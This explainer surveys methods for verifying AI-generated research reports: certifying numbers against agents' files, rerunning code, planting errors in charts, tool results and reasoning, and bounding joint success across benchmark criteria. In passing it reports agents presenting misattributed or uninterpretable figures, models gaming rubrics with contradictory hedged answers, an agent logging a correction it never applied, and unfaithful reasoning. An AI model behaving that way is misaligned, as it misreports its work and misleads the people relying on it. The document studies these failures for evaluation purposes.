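Finally, it repeats the search with ten *decoys*, false values close to the reported one. For 0.4583, the decoys range from 0.4573 to 0.4593. If any decoy scores as well as the reported value, the match could be a coincidence, and the value fails the test.

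A number that passes both tests is "certified". If the value is in the files but fails either test, it is "unattributed", and if the program finds no usable match, it is "untraced".

One paper, for example, gives a physical system's entropy, a measure of disorder, as 0.8749 bits. Two entries match this value, and the better match is labeled "half_chain_entropy_bits". It scores 0.38, higher than any decoy, and the program certifies the number. Another paper gives 0.1000 as a particular model's result. That value occurs 24 times in the agent's files, so a simple search would accept it. But the best match, a setting from a configuration file, scores 0.11, and the program leaves the number unattributed. Both verdicts match the human labels, although the second number missed the threshold only narrowly.

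The method can certify a false statement, such as the sentence "Revenue growth was 10.6% in the third quarter." Suppose the results file has two entries, "revenue growth third quarter" with 6.8 and "revenue growth fourth quarter" with 10.6. Three of the sentence's four main words are in the label of the entry for 10.6, so the score is 3 / (√5 × √4), or about 0.67, far above the threshold. The decoys, from 9.6 to 11.6, match no entries, so the program accepts the sentence. The label of the third-quarter entry contains all four words, but the program never compares it with the sentence because its value is 6.8.

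### Numbers that the program can't verify

The labelled sample contains 211 numbers, excluding settings and extraction errors. The program certified 85 of them, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92%. Given the sample size, the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 97%. Certification is therefore good evidence that a number comes from the result the paper describes.

The program certifies only a small part of a paper, however. Its coverage, the share of all reported results that it certifies, is about 23%. (The share in the sample is higher, at 85 of 211, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues deliberately included many certified numbers.)

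In a sample of 126 numbers it didn't certify, 80 were traceable. A reader who treated "not verified" as "false" would have rejected those 80 supported numbers to catch the 46 unsupported ones.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined 37 of these missed numbers. The reasons for the misses were unrelated to whether the numbers were true. For 13, the program had found the right entry, but the score fell just below the threshold, usually because the sentence reported several results at once and the extra words diluted the overlap. For 6, the decoys scored equally well, as can happen in a large table of similar results. For the other 18, a different entry scored higher than the right one.

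The two tests protect against different errors. The word comparison alone raises precision on the labelled numbers from 77% to 92%, and adding the decoys doesn't improve it further. But the decoys reduce the share of deliberately altered values that the program certifies from 19% to 1.3%. They would therefore matter most if an agent invented its numbers.

### A language model as the verifier

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 on this task. For each number, they gave the model the labelling guide, the passage from the paper and the three best-matching entries from the files. The table compares the methods on 129 numbers that were not used to tune them, 94 of which were traceable.

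| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Share of the 94 traceable numbers found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the value | 127 | 94 | 100% |
| Program | 57 | 51 | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 102 | 91 | 97% |
| Program and model agree | 52 | 51 | 54% |

The model finds nearly all the traceable numbers, but across the full sample of 211 it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, while the program accepted 7. All 19 were misattributed, so the model accepted about three times as many misattributed numbers as the program did.

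This doesn't make the model's approval much less reliable, because the model approves far more numbers overall. In the table, 11% of the numbers each method accepted were unsupported. The program is better for letting through as few errors as possible, and the model is better if a person would otherwise have to check most of the paper by hand.

The program and the model work best together. When both accepted a number, it was traceable in 51 of 52 cases, compared with 40 of 50 when only the model accepted it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest letting the program certify what it can and using the model to sort the rest for human review. The model still depends on the program to find three candidate entries, so it has little basis for judging the number if the right entry isn't among them.

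### Comparing agents by their traceable numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the program on 99 of the benchmark's submissions, which contain 14,577 numbers. It certified an average of 76% of the numbers in papers by GPT-6 Astra and 63% in those by GPT-5.6 Sol. The averages for the seven other agents were between 8% and 17%.

They interpret the gap as a difference in how traceable the agents' numbers are. They note that in the labelled sample, the program certified about half of the traceable numbers for Sol and about half for all the others, so it doesn't seem to work better on any one agent's files. But they chose the sample so that about 40% of the numbers from each submission were certified, which makes these shares more similar across agents.

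The program also finds only about a third of traceable numbers overall. If that were true for every agent, it could hardly have certified 76% of Astra's. It probably works better on some agents' files, perhaps because those files have clearer labels. The papers by the two OpenAI models may well be more traceable, but the gap probably exaggerates the difference. The comparison also included only four of Astra's fifteen papers.

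The program certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers, yet the official judge rated those papers almost as highly as Sol's. The judge applied only two or three criteria about numbers to each paper, so it may have checked a few headline results and missed problems further down. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the uncertified numbers by hand. Some were traceable but appeared in sentences crowded with other figures, and the agent had apparently computed others while writing and never saved them. The researchers treat their explanation for the mismatch as a hypothesis.

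They recommend that agents label results clearly and have code insert them into the text, which they expect would prevent most of the misattribution they found. But an agent that confuses two results can still tell the code to insert the wrong one, such as the fourth quarter's 10.6% in the sentence about the third quarter.

### Running the code again

A more demanding check is to rerun the code and see whether it produces the reported number. In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues (2026) did this for 75 papers by five AI research systems. For the worst system, the new score matched the paper's in only 42% of cases. They also had language models check each paper's description of its method against the code. The share of papers that passed ranged from 20% to 80% among the four existing systems.

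Meng and colleagues built the fifth system, ScientistOne, themselves. While drafting, it tags every factual claim with a pointer to its source, such as a line in a log or an entry in a score file, and a program checks the tags. A second check follows once the text is finished, because rewording can introduce new errors. The scores matched in all 12 papers that the audit could test, and the description matched the code in 14 of 15. It is unsurprising that the system does well on an audit designed by its own developers, but the result suggests that recording sources during writing helps.

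A report can misdescribe how a number was produced even when running the code reproduces that number. In *Beyond the Text*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited 96 projects by AI agents, each with a report and its code. Running the code gave the reported results in 33 projects, but in 8 of those, the code did not do what the report described. One of those 8 reports credited a drop in error from 0.1829 to 0.1539 to a particular technique, but the code used a different one.

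A failed rerun doesn't prove that a number is false, either. One project reported an image quality score of 32.24, and the audit got only 30.66. But the audit could not run the full procedure, because the file that should have contained the trained model was a web page. The audit left out another 92 projects, mostly because their data or trained models were unavailable.

Shen and colleagues also tested an automatic auditor against their manual findings. Their figures imply that it caught 23 of the 28 projects whose code conflicted with the report, but wrongly flagged 16 of the other 68. This suggests that comparing a description with code is harder than comparing two numbers.

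### Good provenance for a bad result

Provenance shows that a run produced a number, but not that the calculation was correct. If a program saves annual growth as 23% instead of 30% because it divided by the wrong quarter's revenue, the 23% in the report is still traceable, and rerunning the program will produce 23% again.

Fei and colleagues describe a subtler case. An agent compared a simple forecasting model with a neural network and reported that the simple model's error was 22.4% lower. The agent had run both models and calculated the difference correctly. But the neural network had learned almost nothing and predicted barely better than a constant average, so beating it proved very little. The agent called the main finding "uninterpretable" in its own review of the paper, but still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure.

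Miyai and colleagues' system produced false improvements on a task that requires telling familiar kinds of images from unfamiliar ones. The agent adjusted the scores in each batch of test images using that batch's own statistics. Every batch contained only familiar or only unfamiliar images, so the adjustment used information about the right answer. The code really did output the higher scores, so a provenance check would have accepted them. Miyai and colleagues, who had developed the original method, recognised the mistake because they knew how the data is arranged in such tests.

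## Introducing an error on purpose to see whether the text follows

Rerunning a report's code can show whether a number is reproducible, but not whether the model used the chart to write the text beside it. The finished report doesn't show this either, and asking the model doesn't settle the question, because its answer may also be unfounded.

To test whether the text is based on a chart, someone can change one bar, keep everything else the same and have the model write the text again. If the text is based on that bar, it should change too. This is more informative than leaving out the charts, as Lin and Tang did in one of their tests, because a missing chart also changes what the model has to write about.

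### A test on the revenue report

The following design is an illustration with invented results, not a reported study. Suppose a system draws a chart from the spreadsheet and has one model summarise the figures. A second model, the writer, receives the table, the chart and the summary. A tester runs this system ten times in each of four conditions:

- nothing altered
- 74 instead of 47 in the spreadsheet, and therefore also in the chart and the summary
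- 74 in the chart alone, in both the bar and its label
- 74 in the summary alone

The unaltered runs control for random variation, since a model may write different text each time from the same inputs.

The ten texts won't contain identical sentences, so the tester needs a fixed set of questions to compare them. *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References* (2023) used this approach for obituaries that a model had written from partly false data. The researchers wrote a question for each type of fact in the data, and a model answered it from the obituary alone. Five questions would do for the revenue report:

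| Question | Answer with 47 | Answer with 74 |
|---|---|---|
| Did revenue rise every quarter? | Yes | No |
| Which quarter was the highest? | Fourth | Third |
| What was the total? | $183 million | $210 million |
| How far was the fourth quarter above the first? | 30% | 30% |
| Did the total exceed $150 million? | Yes | Yes |

A text based on the altered figure should give new answers to the first three questions and the same answers to the last two. That leads to two measures:

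response rate = answers that change as the altered figure implies / answers that should change

side-effect rate = answers that change / answers that should not change

Ten texts give 30 answers that should change and 20 that should not. If 27 of the 30 change as expected and 1 of the 20 changes, the response rate is 90% and the side-effect rate is 5%. A side effect might be a claim that revenue fell over the whole year, based on the drop from 74 to 52. If a text leaves out the total, the tester should record that separately, because a model may omit a figure when its inputs conflict.

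Ten runs can reveal a strong dependence but not rule out a weak one. If each text had a 26% chance of following the chart, there would still be about a 5% chance that none of the ten did. The 30 answers aren't 30 independent trials, since a writer that uses 74 for one answer will probably use it for the others.

### What the results would mean

Here are invented response rates for four writers. In the unaltered runs, each writer gave the answers that fit 74 about 3% of the time.

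| Writer | Spreadsheet altered | Chart alone altered | Summary alone altered | Likely basis of the text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 93% | 7% | 3% | The table |
| B | 90% | 87% | 3% | The chart |
| C | 93% | 3% | 90% | The summary |
| D | 7% | 3% | 3% | Expectation |

Writers A and D both ignore an altered chart, but for different reasons. Writer A takes its figures from the correct table, so its text stays correct when the chart is wrong. Writer D would report steady growth whatever the data were. Altering the spreadsheet instead distinguishes the two, because only Writer A's text then changes.

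A low response rate has other possible explanations. The notebooks where models run code keep data they have already loaded, so a later change to the spreadsheet may never reach the writer. In a system that writes the text before the chart, altering the chart can't affect the text. A writer may also notice that the chart conflicts with the table and trust the table. That writer has still used the chart, and a remark about the conflict in its text would show this.

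A jump to 74 looks like a typing error, and a careful writer might correct it. The tester could repeat the experiment with 54, which is less conspicuous but still ends the steady rise and makes the third quarter the highest. A value of 48 would be a poor choice because it leaves four of the five answers unchanged.

### Mistakes planted in a model's reasoning

The method has a precedent in research on *chain-of-thought* reasoning, the steps that a model writes out before it answers. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the answer depends on those steps. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning with a mistaken version, let the model continue from there and checked whether its final answer changed.

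In one example, 30% of a population owns a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The correct share of the population with at least four is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. When the 24% was changed to 20%, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the choices, and picked 4.67%, which was also wrong.

The answer changed roughly half the time on algebra problems but only about 7% of the time on easy science questions, averaged over the points at which the mistake occurred. The model could answer 96% of those science questions without any written reasoning, so it had little need for the steps. This resembles Writer D, whose text doesn't depend on the chart because the model already has an answer. Lanham and colleagues also found that larger, more capable models relied less on their written reasoning in most tasks.

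The way a model reasons through a question can change how much its answer relies on earlier steps. In *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), planted mistakes changed 9.6% of answers after ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning. When the model split the question into smaller ones, the mistakes changed 28.7% or 33.6% of answers, depending on the method.

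In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) ran a newer test on twelve open-weight reasoning models. They inserted a flawed argument for an answer the model had not given. They counted the reasoning as faithful if the model's output was coherent both with and without the insertion, and the insertion changed either the answer or the conclusion of the reasoning. By this standard, 49.7% of outputs were unfaithful. On questions about whether a table supports a claim, the figure was about 42%.

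Most failures came from incoherence. Some models continued from the flawed argument, then gave the right answer without explaining why they had abandoned it. Han and colleagues call this a silent correction. A correct sentence under a wrong chart in a report may also be a silent correction.

Taken literally, the definition also labels a model "unfaithful" if it spots the flaw, explains it and returns to its original answer, which isn't bad behavior, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. The revenue test has the same problem when only the chart is wrong, since the best writer has a low response rate.

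### Altered source texts and tables

*Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) may describe the closest published experiment to the revenue test. Researchers edited radiology reports and had models summarise them for patients. When the edit replaced a medical term, GPT-5-mini's summaries fully reflected the change about 40% of the time and partly reflected it another 42%. When the edit removed the impression, the section with the radiologist's conclusions, the summaries reflected the change almost 90% of the time.

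The gap may exist because the rest of the report still describes the original finding, so a model can work out that a single term is wrong. If so, a low response rate may reflect careful reading, but it could also mean that the model wrote what such reports usually contain.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, tested more directly whether models answer from what they expect rather than from the table. They took a database of football players, clubs and countries and changed facts that models probably know, such as capitals and birth dates. They updated related fields together to keep the tables consistent, which the revenue test also requires if the spreadsheet has a row for the annual total. Models answered 214 questions from both the original and the altered tables.

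| Type of question | Drop in GPT-5.4-Mini's accuracy on the altered tables |
|---|---|
| Reading one row of one table | 0 points |
| Following a link between tables | 10.1 points |
| Combining or comparing records, often over time | 18.9 points |

The model read single altered values as accurately as genuine ones, but had more trouble combining altered values. A test that only asks for third-quarter revenue could therefore miss a problem with claims about trends and totals. In many of the changed answers that Wang and Liu read, the models now justified them with real-world knowledge instead of the table. A well-known company would be a poor subject for the revenue test unless the tester wanted to measure this effect, because the model may have memorized its real revenue.

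### Altered charts

In *Chartographer*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) did a similar test with charts. They converted existing charts into code, changed the data and drew ten new versions of each. Models answered the same question about the original and the new versions, except where the new data required different wording. Jiang and colleagues then looked at cases in which a model had answered correctly for the original. These are the averages for proprietary models:

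| Type of chart | Right answer for the new chart | Different wrong answer | Old answer repeated, now wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional charts (ChartQA) | 92.9% | 6.6% | 0.5% |
| Scientific figures (CharXiv) | 72.6% | 21.4% | 6.0% |
| Varied designs, hard questions (ChartMuseum) | 57.9% | 32.7% | 9.4% |

Most failures were new wrong answers, so a text that changes after its chart is edited may not have picked up the edited value. The response rate therefore counts only changes in the expected direction. The first column mixes the two measures, because a repeated answer counts as right if it didn't need to change.

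As a control, Jiang and colleagues redrew each chart with its original data, in case the redrawing itself affected the answers. Redrawing the scientific figures raised the proprietary models' average accuracy from 59% to 65%, perhaps because the new pictures were sharper. The revenue test should include the same control, because a tester who compared an altered, redrawn chart with the original picture could mistake the effect of redrawing for a response to the changed data.

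Five GPT models had 321 failures on the hardest charts, meaning that a model got the original right but at least one new version wrong. Only 216 of these (67%) recurred in both of two further runs, so a single run would have made some unstable results look like a lasting weakness. These experiments measured short answers, and a model that reads a chart correctly when asked about it may still not use it when writing a report.

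### Altered tool results

In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) changed the results that data-analysis agents received from their tools but left the source tables intact, which is like altering only the summary. In one example, an agent asks which store had the highest revenue. The tool finds Store B, with $450,000, but the agent receives "Store A" with the same amount. Looking at the table will expose the error, but checking whether the amount is plausible won't, because the amount hasn't changed.

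On 118 tasks, agents in three software frameworks succeeded 92% to 99% of the time with genuine results. With altered results, their success rates fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. These drops understate the effect of a wrong result, because the altered result never reached the agent in 14% to 26% of the runs. If those runs succeeded at the usual rate, the drop in the others was roughly 30 to 53 points.

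Starting again helped more than checking the first answer. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the success rate was 89% for one attempt, 90% when a second run verified the first answer, and 100% when the second run started again. But the tester altered only one result per task, so the second run could get the correct result. In a controlled test on public tables, fresh attempts succeeded in all 48 cases with correct results and in none of the 48 cases where the relevant results were still wrong. For the same reason, regenerating a report from the same faulty summary is unlikely to fix the error.

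An agent may also resist a wrong result because it can calculate the right one itself. *What the Trace Shows and What the Label Says* (2026) allows for this with a test that corrupts some calculator results in arithmetic problems and some chemical properties that agents look up and can't recalculate.

Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, changed the agents' requests instead of the results. If an agent asked for the weather in London, the test might request and return Manchester's instead. Over 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. It rose by 44.7 percentage points in the pairs where all the altered run's requests went through without an error message.

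A panel of three model judges put the increase at only 2.5 points on the same pairs. The judges' reference texts, such as "Weather analysis for Mumbai", describe the task but don't give the correct temperature. Gurram got the larger figure from a program that compared each answer with the right data. A judge in the revenue test would also need the expected answers, because a text based on 74 can be just as fluent as one based on 47.

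Agents seldom seem to question their inputs. In *AgentPerturb*, Xu, Han and colleagues (2026) altered instructions, earlier context and tool descriptions for ten models. Relative to scores without alterations, average scores fell by 21.8% on one set of tasks and 26.4% on another, but the losses varied widely between models. On the first set, GPT-5.6 Sol lost 5.7% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash lost 46.6%, the most of any model. When the researchers read 30 of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's failures, they found that it rarely questioned the altered information and often passed it on unchecked.

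### Predicting how far an error will travel

Testing every possible error in a long chain of models would take many runs. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a shortcut called REPA, which measures how each agent responds to a changed input, then combines these responses to predict the effect on the final output.

The measurements come from pairs of runs, one normal and one with a planted error. A model compares the two runs at each step and scores how much their content differs, from 0 to 1. From many pairs, REPA estimates how strongly each agent passes on a change. It then predicts the final effect by multiplying these strengths along each path from the error to the output and adding the products.

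Suppose a planted error changes a table by 0.5 on this scale. An analyst model reads the table and passes on 80% of the change, and a writer passes on 50% of what it receives from the analyst.

change in the analyst's summary = 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4

change in the writer's text = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2

If the writer also reads the altered table directly, and this second path adds 0.1, the predicted total is 0.3. The real model scores four kinds of error separately, including factual errors and hallucinations, so each strength is a small matrix instead of a single number. The matrix can represent cases where one kind of error upstream leads to another kind downstream. If agents send work back for revision, REPA treats each round as a new step.

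Yu and colleagues tested this on six ways of organising agents, such as a simple sequence, a debate and a vote, with three Qwen models. They ranked the test conditions by how strongly the planted errors affected the output, and compared that ranking with the predicted one. The average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Direct regression, which predicts the final change from the initial one without using the steps in between, reached 0.47.

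REPA was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25. Part of its lead in ranking may come from having information about where the error entered. The direct regression used the same formula for errors that reached all agents and errors that reached only one, although their effects are very different. Factual errors lowered the accuracy of final answers by 16 to 27 points in the first case and by about 2 to 4 points in the second. The model that scored the changes also received information about the planted errors. It was instructed not to treat this information as evidence, but the information may still have influenced the scores.

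REPA measures text messages between agents. Extending it to charts would require scoring how much two charts differ and measuring how strongly a writer responds to that difference. Multiplying response strengths may also work poorly for true-or-false claims, because such a claim stays true only until the error exceeds its margin.

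## What separate scores for each part imply about the whole

Planted errors can show whether one part of a report depends on another, but most evaluations only grade the finished parts. A *component score* is the grade or success rate of one part, measured without regard to the others. Component scores alone don't determine the *joint success rate*, which is the share of reports in which every required part is correct. The joint success rate is more useful because readers usually need the whole report to be right.

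If a system's charts are right in 90% of its reports and its text is right in 95%, both are right in somewhere between 85% and 90% of reports. The figure is 90% if every report with wrong text also has a wrong chart. It is 85% if no report has both errors, because 10% of reports then have a wrong chart and another 5% have wrong text. If the errors are independent, so that a wrong chart makes wrong text neither more nor less likely, the figure is 0.90 × 0.95, or 85.5%.

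The average of the two scores is 92.5%, which is higher than the joint success rate can be, because a whole report can't be right more often than its least accurate part.

### Bounds for any number of parts

The same reasoning works for more parts. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the shares of reports in which each part is right, and *J* is the joint success rate, then

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ − (*n* − 1)) ≤ *J* ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₙ)

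These are the Fréchet bounds. The lower bound assumes that no two parts fail in the same report, unless there are too many failures to avoid overlap. The upper bound assumes that the other parts fail only in reports where the weakest part also fails. Both cases are possible, so the component scores alone can't give a narrower range.

For a report with five equally reliable parts, the bounds are:

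| Each part is right in | Lowest joint success rate | Joint success rate if errors are independent | Highest joint success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% of reports | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| 95% of reports | 75% | 77% | 95% |
| 90% of reports | 50% | 59% | 90% |
| 80% of reports | 0% | 33% | 80% |

If a report has five parts and each part is correct 90% of the time, the whole report could be correct anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. At 80% per part, a system might never produce a correct report, because each report could have exactly one wrong part. The range narrows as the parts get better, so component scores are less misleading for a very reliable system.

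Knowing how often two parts fail together also narrows the range. *Tight Probability Bounds with Pairwise Independence* (2020) shows that the lower bound on the joint success rate rises if every pair of parts fails independently. With five parts at 90%, each pair would then fail together in 1% of reports, and the joint success rate must be between 54% and 60%. It is 54% if all five parts fail in the same 1% of reports, and 60% if no more than two parts ever fail together.

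In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) calculate a guaranteed minimum for chains of AI agents from measured quantities about how the agents succeed or fail together. For one chain of four agents, the minimum was 24.6% with ten of these quantities and 41.2% with fourteen. The four additional quantities also shrank the range of possible values by 86%.

The bounds must be calculated from shares of reports, but many published scores measure something else. For example, a chart score of 90% may mean that 90% of all charts are right. If every report has five charts, the share of reports with no wrong chart could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Errors in the text could make the share of fully correct reports lower still.

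Lin and Tang checked reports by hand and found wrong numbers in 38.5% of them and mismatched charts in 22%. Between 39.5% and 61.5% of the reports must therefore have been free of both problems. The share would be 48% if the two problems were independent, but the published figures don't show that they were.

### Two systems with the same scores

Suppose two systems each write 200 reports, and each produces 20 wrong charts and 10 wrong texts. In System A, every wrong text accompanies a wrong chart. In System B, no report contains both.

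| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and text both right | 180 | 170 |
| Only the chart wrong | 10 | 20 |
| Only the text wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Both wrong | 10 | 0 |
| **Chart score** | 90% | 90% |
| **Text score** | 95% | 95% |
| **Joint success rate** | 90% | 85% |

System A might write its text sometimes from the chart and sometimes from the table, so that about half of its chart errors reach the text. System B might make both the chart and the text from the table and occasionally make a mistake in one or the other, so its errors look independent. If errors are independent, one report on average would have errors in both the chart and the text, and there is about a one-in-three chance that none would.

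System A is more reliable, but its errors can be harder to find. In up to 10 of its reports, the chart and text are both wrong and agree with each other, so comparing them doesn't reveal the error. The number may be lower because two wrong parts can also disagree. In System B's reports, the chart and text are never both wrong, so comparing them can reveal an error if the text makes a claim that the error affects.

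Suppose a company detects and discards every report in which the chart and text disagree. System B is left with 170 reports, all of them right. System A is left with up to 190, of which 10, or about 5%, are wrong. System A is the better choice without this check, but a company that can do without the discarded reports may prefer System B.

The component scores can't distinguish the two systems, but one more number would. For two parts,

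joint success rate = 1 − share of wrong charts − share of wrong texts + share of reports with both wrong

An evaluation that grades each part of each report already has the last figure and only needs to publish it.

### Failures shared by copies of one model

Failures can overlap heavily. Bhardwaj and colleagues ran 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another, and scored both agents with fixed rules instead of a model judge. When both agents ran on the same 24-billion-parameter Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where at least one failed.

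The two agents' failures overlapped less when the second agent used a different model. Choosing one from another company made no significant further difference. Some of the shared failures may be propagated errors, because the second agent received the first one's work. But the effect of changing the model suggests that two copies of a model also tend to have the same weaknesses.

Whether an overlap is good or bad depends on the second agent's job. If a report needs a correct chart from one agent and correct text from the other, it is better for them to fail on the same reports. If the second agent is supposed to catch the first one's mistakes, an overlap means it catches fewer of them. Suppose a writer fails on 10% of reports and a reviewer, working alone, would also fail on 10%. If the failures are independent, both fail on 1% of reports. With an overlap as large as the one in the experiment,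 both fail on about 9.5%, so the reviewer catches almost none of the writer's failures.

The 90% figure also reflects how often each part fails, so it is not a pure measure of dependence. In System A, every report with wrong text also has a wrong chart, but both parts are wrong in only 10 of the 20 reports with an error. That is 50%, the highest figure possible with those component scores. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that measures of this kind can even reverse the order of two conditions when failure rates differ.

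### APEX-Agents and the independence assumption

*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) provides data for a rough test of independence. The benchmark, which the company Mercor released in January 2026, has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. A model judge grades each output against a *rubric*, a list of pass-or-fail criteria.

The best system at the time, Gemini 3 Flash, met 39.5% of the criteria on average and all of them in 24.0% of its runs. Each task has about four criteria. If the system met each one independently with a probability of 39.5%, it would meet all four in about 2.4% of runs (0.395⁴ ≈ 0.024), which is a tenth of the actual figure.

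That comparison exaggerates the effect because the number of criteria per task varies from 1 to 10. Ninety-two tasks have only one criterion, so meeting it means meeting all of them, and another 79 have two. After accounting for this, if meeting each criterion were independent of meeting the others, the system would meet all the criteria in 11% to 13% of runs, depending on how the remaining criteria are distributed. The true rate is still about twice that.

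The failures cluster too. Gemini 3 Flash met none of the criteria in 40.3% of its runs, while independence predicts only 22% to 27%.

Newer models show the same pattern on the original 480 tasks. The Claude Fable 5 scores are from Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed*, and the Grok 4.5 scores are from Mercor's *Grok 4.5 and GPT-5.6 land on APEX*.

| Model | Criteria met on average | All criteria met | Prediction if criteria were independent |
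|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.5% | 24.0% | 11–13% |
| Grok 4.5 | 50.9% | 34.2% | 16–20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59.2% | 43.3% | 21–26% |

Multiplying component scores would therefore have understated all three models, and the average would have overstated them.

One likely reason for the clustering is that some tasks are much harder than others. GPT-5.6 Sol met all the criteria in 37.7% of its runs. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have passed about 2% of them in all four attempts and failed about 15% in all four. Mercor reports that it passed 28% of them in all four attempts and failed 51% in all four.

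A spreadsheet with confusing headings could spoil both the chart and the text of a report, even if the model made each of them separately from the spreadsheet. Failures that occur together in a report are therefore not evidence that errors propagate from one part to another. Only planting an error in the chart alone would distinguish propagation from a shared source of error.

APEX-Agents also provides only indirect evidence about reports with charts. In 422 of the 480 tasks, the output is a message, so the criteria usually apply to different statements in one text. Statements in the same message may depend on the same intermediate figure more often than a chart and a paragraph do.

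### Answers that contradict themselves and still pass

Grading each criterion separately can also reward contradictions. In *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1*, Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) report that models had raised their scores by giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer. The criteria checked whether the correct answer was present, so adding a wrong one didn't lower the score. Under this rule, a message that gives the year's revenue as both $183 million and $210 million would pass if either figure was correct.

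The revised benchmark has 240 tasks, and its judge gives no credit for a criterion when the model hedges in this way. Some older models lost more than 20% of their score to this rule despite a warning in the instructions, while the newest models lost little or nothing.

Scores on the revised tasks are much higher. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* puts Gemini 4 Carbon first, with 84.2% of runs meeting every criterion, followed by Gemini 4 Argon with 82.4% and Claude Fable 5.2 with 80.1%. These figures aren't comparable with January's, because Mercor changed the tasks, supporting files and judge, but they do show that the low joint success rates of early 2026 are out of date.

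The judge's mistakes can also add up across criteria. In a test on hand-labelled criteria, the new judge rejected 8.0% of the criteria that outputs had met (its false negative rate). Mercor's *APEX-Agents 1.1* reports that the revised tasks have about four criteria on average. If the mistakes were independent, the judge would fail a perfect output on a four-criterion task 28% of the time (1 − 0.92⁴), and a score of 84.2% would be hard to reach even for a perfect system. The mistakes must therefore cluster in certain outputs too, or be rarer in normal use than in the test.

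### How a weighted total hides a contradiction

Many benchmarks combine component scores into a weighted total, so a high score for one part can make up for a low score for another. Lin and Tang gave MM-ReportBench two judges partly to prevent this, but the total still adds the judges' scores together.

The text contributes 60% of the total score and the charts 40%. Consistency is one of four equally weighted text scores, so it contributes 15% of the total. An otherwise perfect report with a consistency score of zero would therefore score 85, far above the best tested system's 68.9.

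Under the benchmark's rules, a report gets a consistency score of zero if its text contradicts its charts, or if the text never mentions or explains them. The total of 85 could therefore go to a report whose text and charts are correct but unrelated, which might be acceptable. But the worse of two reports can also get the higher total.

The two reports with the same faulty revenue chart, whose consistency scores came out at 17 and 92, are an example. The first has three correct sentences. The second repeats the chart's error in two of its three sentences. Suppose both get full marks for everything that the error doesn't affect:

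| Score | Weight | Correct text | Text that repeats the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 15% | 100 | 100 |
| Factual support | 15% | 100 | 67 |
| Novelty | 15% | 100 | 100 |
| Consistency | 15% | 17 | 92 |
| Agreement of chart with data | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| Other chart scores | 30% | 100 | 100 |
| **Total** | | **77.5** | **83.8** |

The report with more errors scores about six points higher. The 67 is based on the assumption that the false sentences lower only the accuracy half of the factual score, not the half for coverage of key findings. If they lowered coverage just as much, the second report would still score higher, at 78.8.

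This happens because consistency counts for 15% of the total and the accuracy of the numbers in the text for only 7.5%. An editor who corrected the two false sentences but missed the faulty chart would lower the report's score.

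## Grading parts that depend on one another

When a model uses one part of a report to produce another, a grader has to decide how many times to count a mistake that appears in both, and whether good work elsewhere can make up for it.

### Long projects in DeliverBench

*DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 11 projects that experts helped reconstruct from real work, such as refinancing a company, auditing its computer systems and processing a drug safety report. The projects contain 150 subtasks. An agent keeps one workspace throughout a project, so it starts each subtask with its own earlier files, including any mistakes in them. Almost two thirds of the input files arrive after the project has begun, and some change facts the agent has already used.

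A model judge scores the agent's work after each subtask. At the end, it grades the whole package on the quality of each file, the consistency of the files with one another, and whether the recipient could accept and use the package.

| System | Average on subtasks | Final delivery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.7 | 63.7 | 13.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 73.2 | 60.4 | 12.8 |
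| Kimi K3 | 70.7 | 59.4 | 11.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.9 | 58.2 | 15.8 |
| GLM 5.2 | 63.0 | 44.5 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 58.1 | 40.4 | 17.7 |

Every system scored lower on final delivery than on the subtasks, by 11.3 to 18.5 points.

In one project, which examined a manufacturer's finances for an investor, the client corrected a 2026 payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. GLM 5.2 put the new amount in the workbook's change note but left the old one in the spending schedule, where the calculations still used it. Anyone who read only the note would think the agent had applied the correction.

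In the audit project, the systems were better at recording changes than at carrying them through to other files. All seven met the four criteria that dealt directly with the reviewer's comments. Only four systems passed the check that the changes had reached the other affected files, and only one passed the check that a reader could trace the matter from file to file.

Agents sometimes repaired their earlier work too. In a fraud investigation, Claude Opus 5 failed to submit a workbook of bank transactions and scored 0 for that subtask. It noticed the omission during the next subtask, rebuilt the workbook with 3,327 rows, and ended with the best final score on the project. The 0 still counts in its subtask average, although the final package is no longer missing the workbook.

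### What the gap measures

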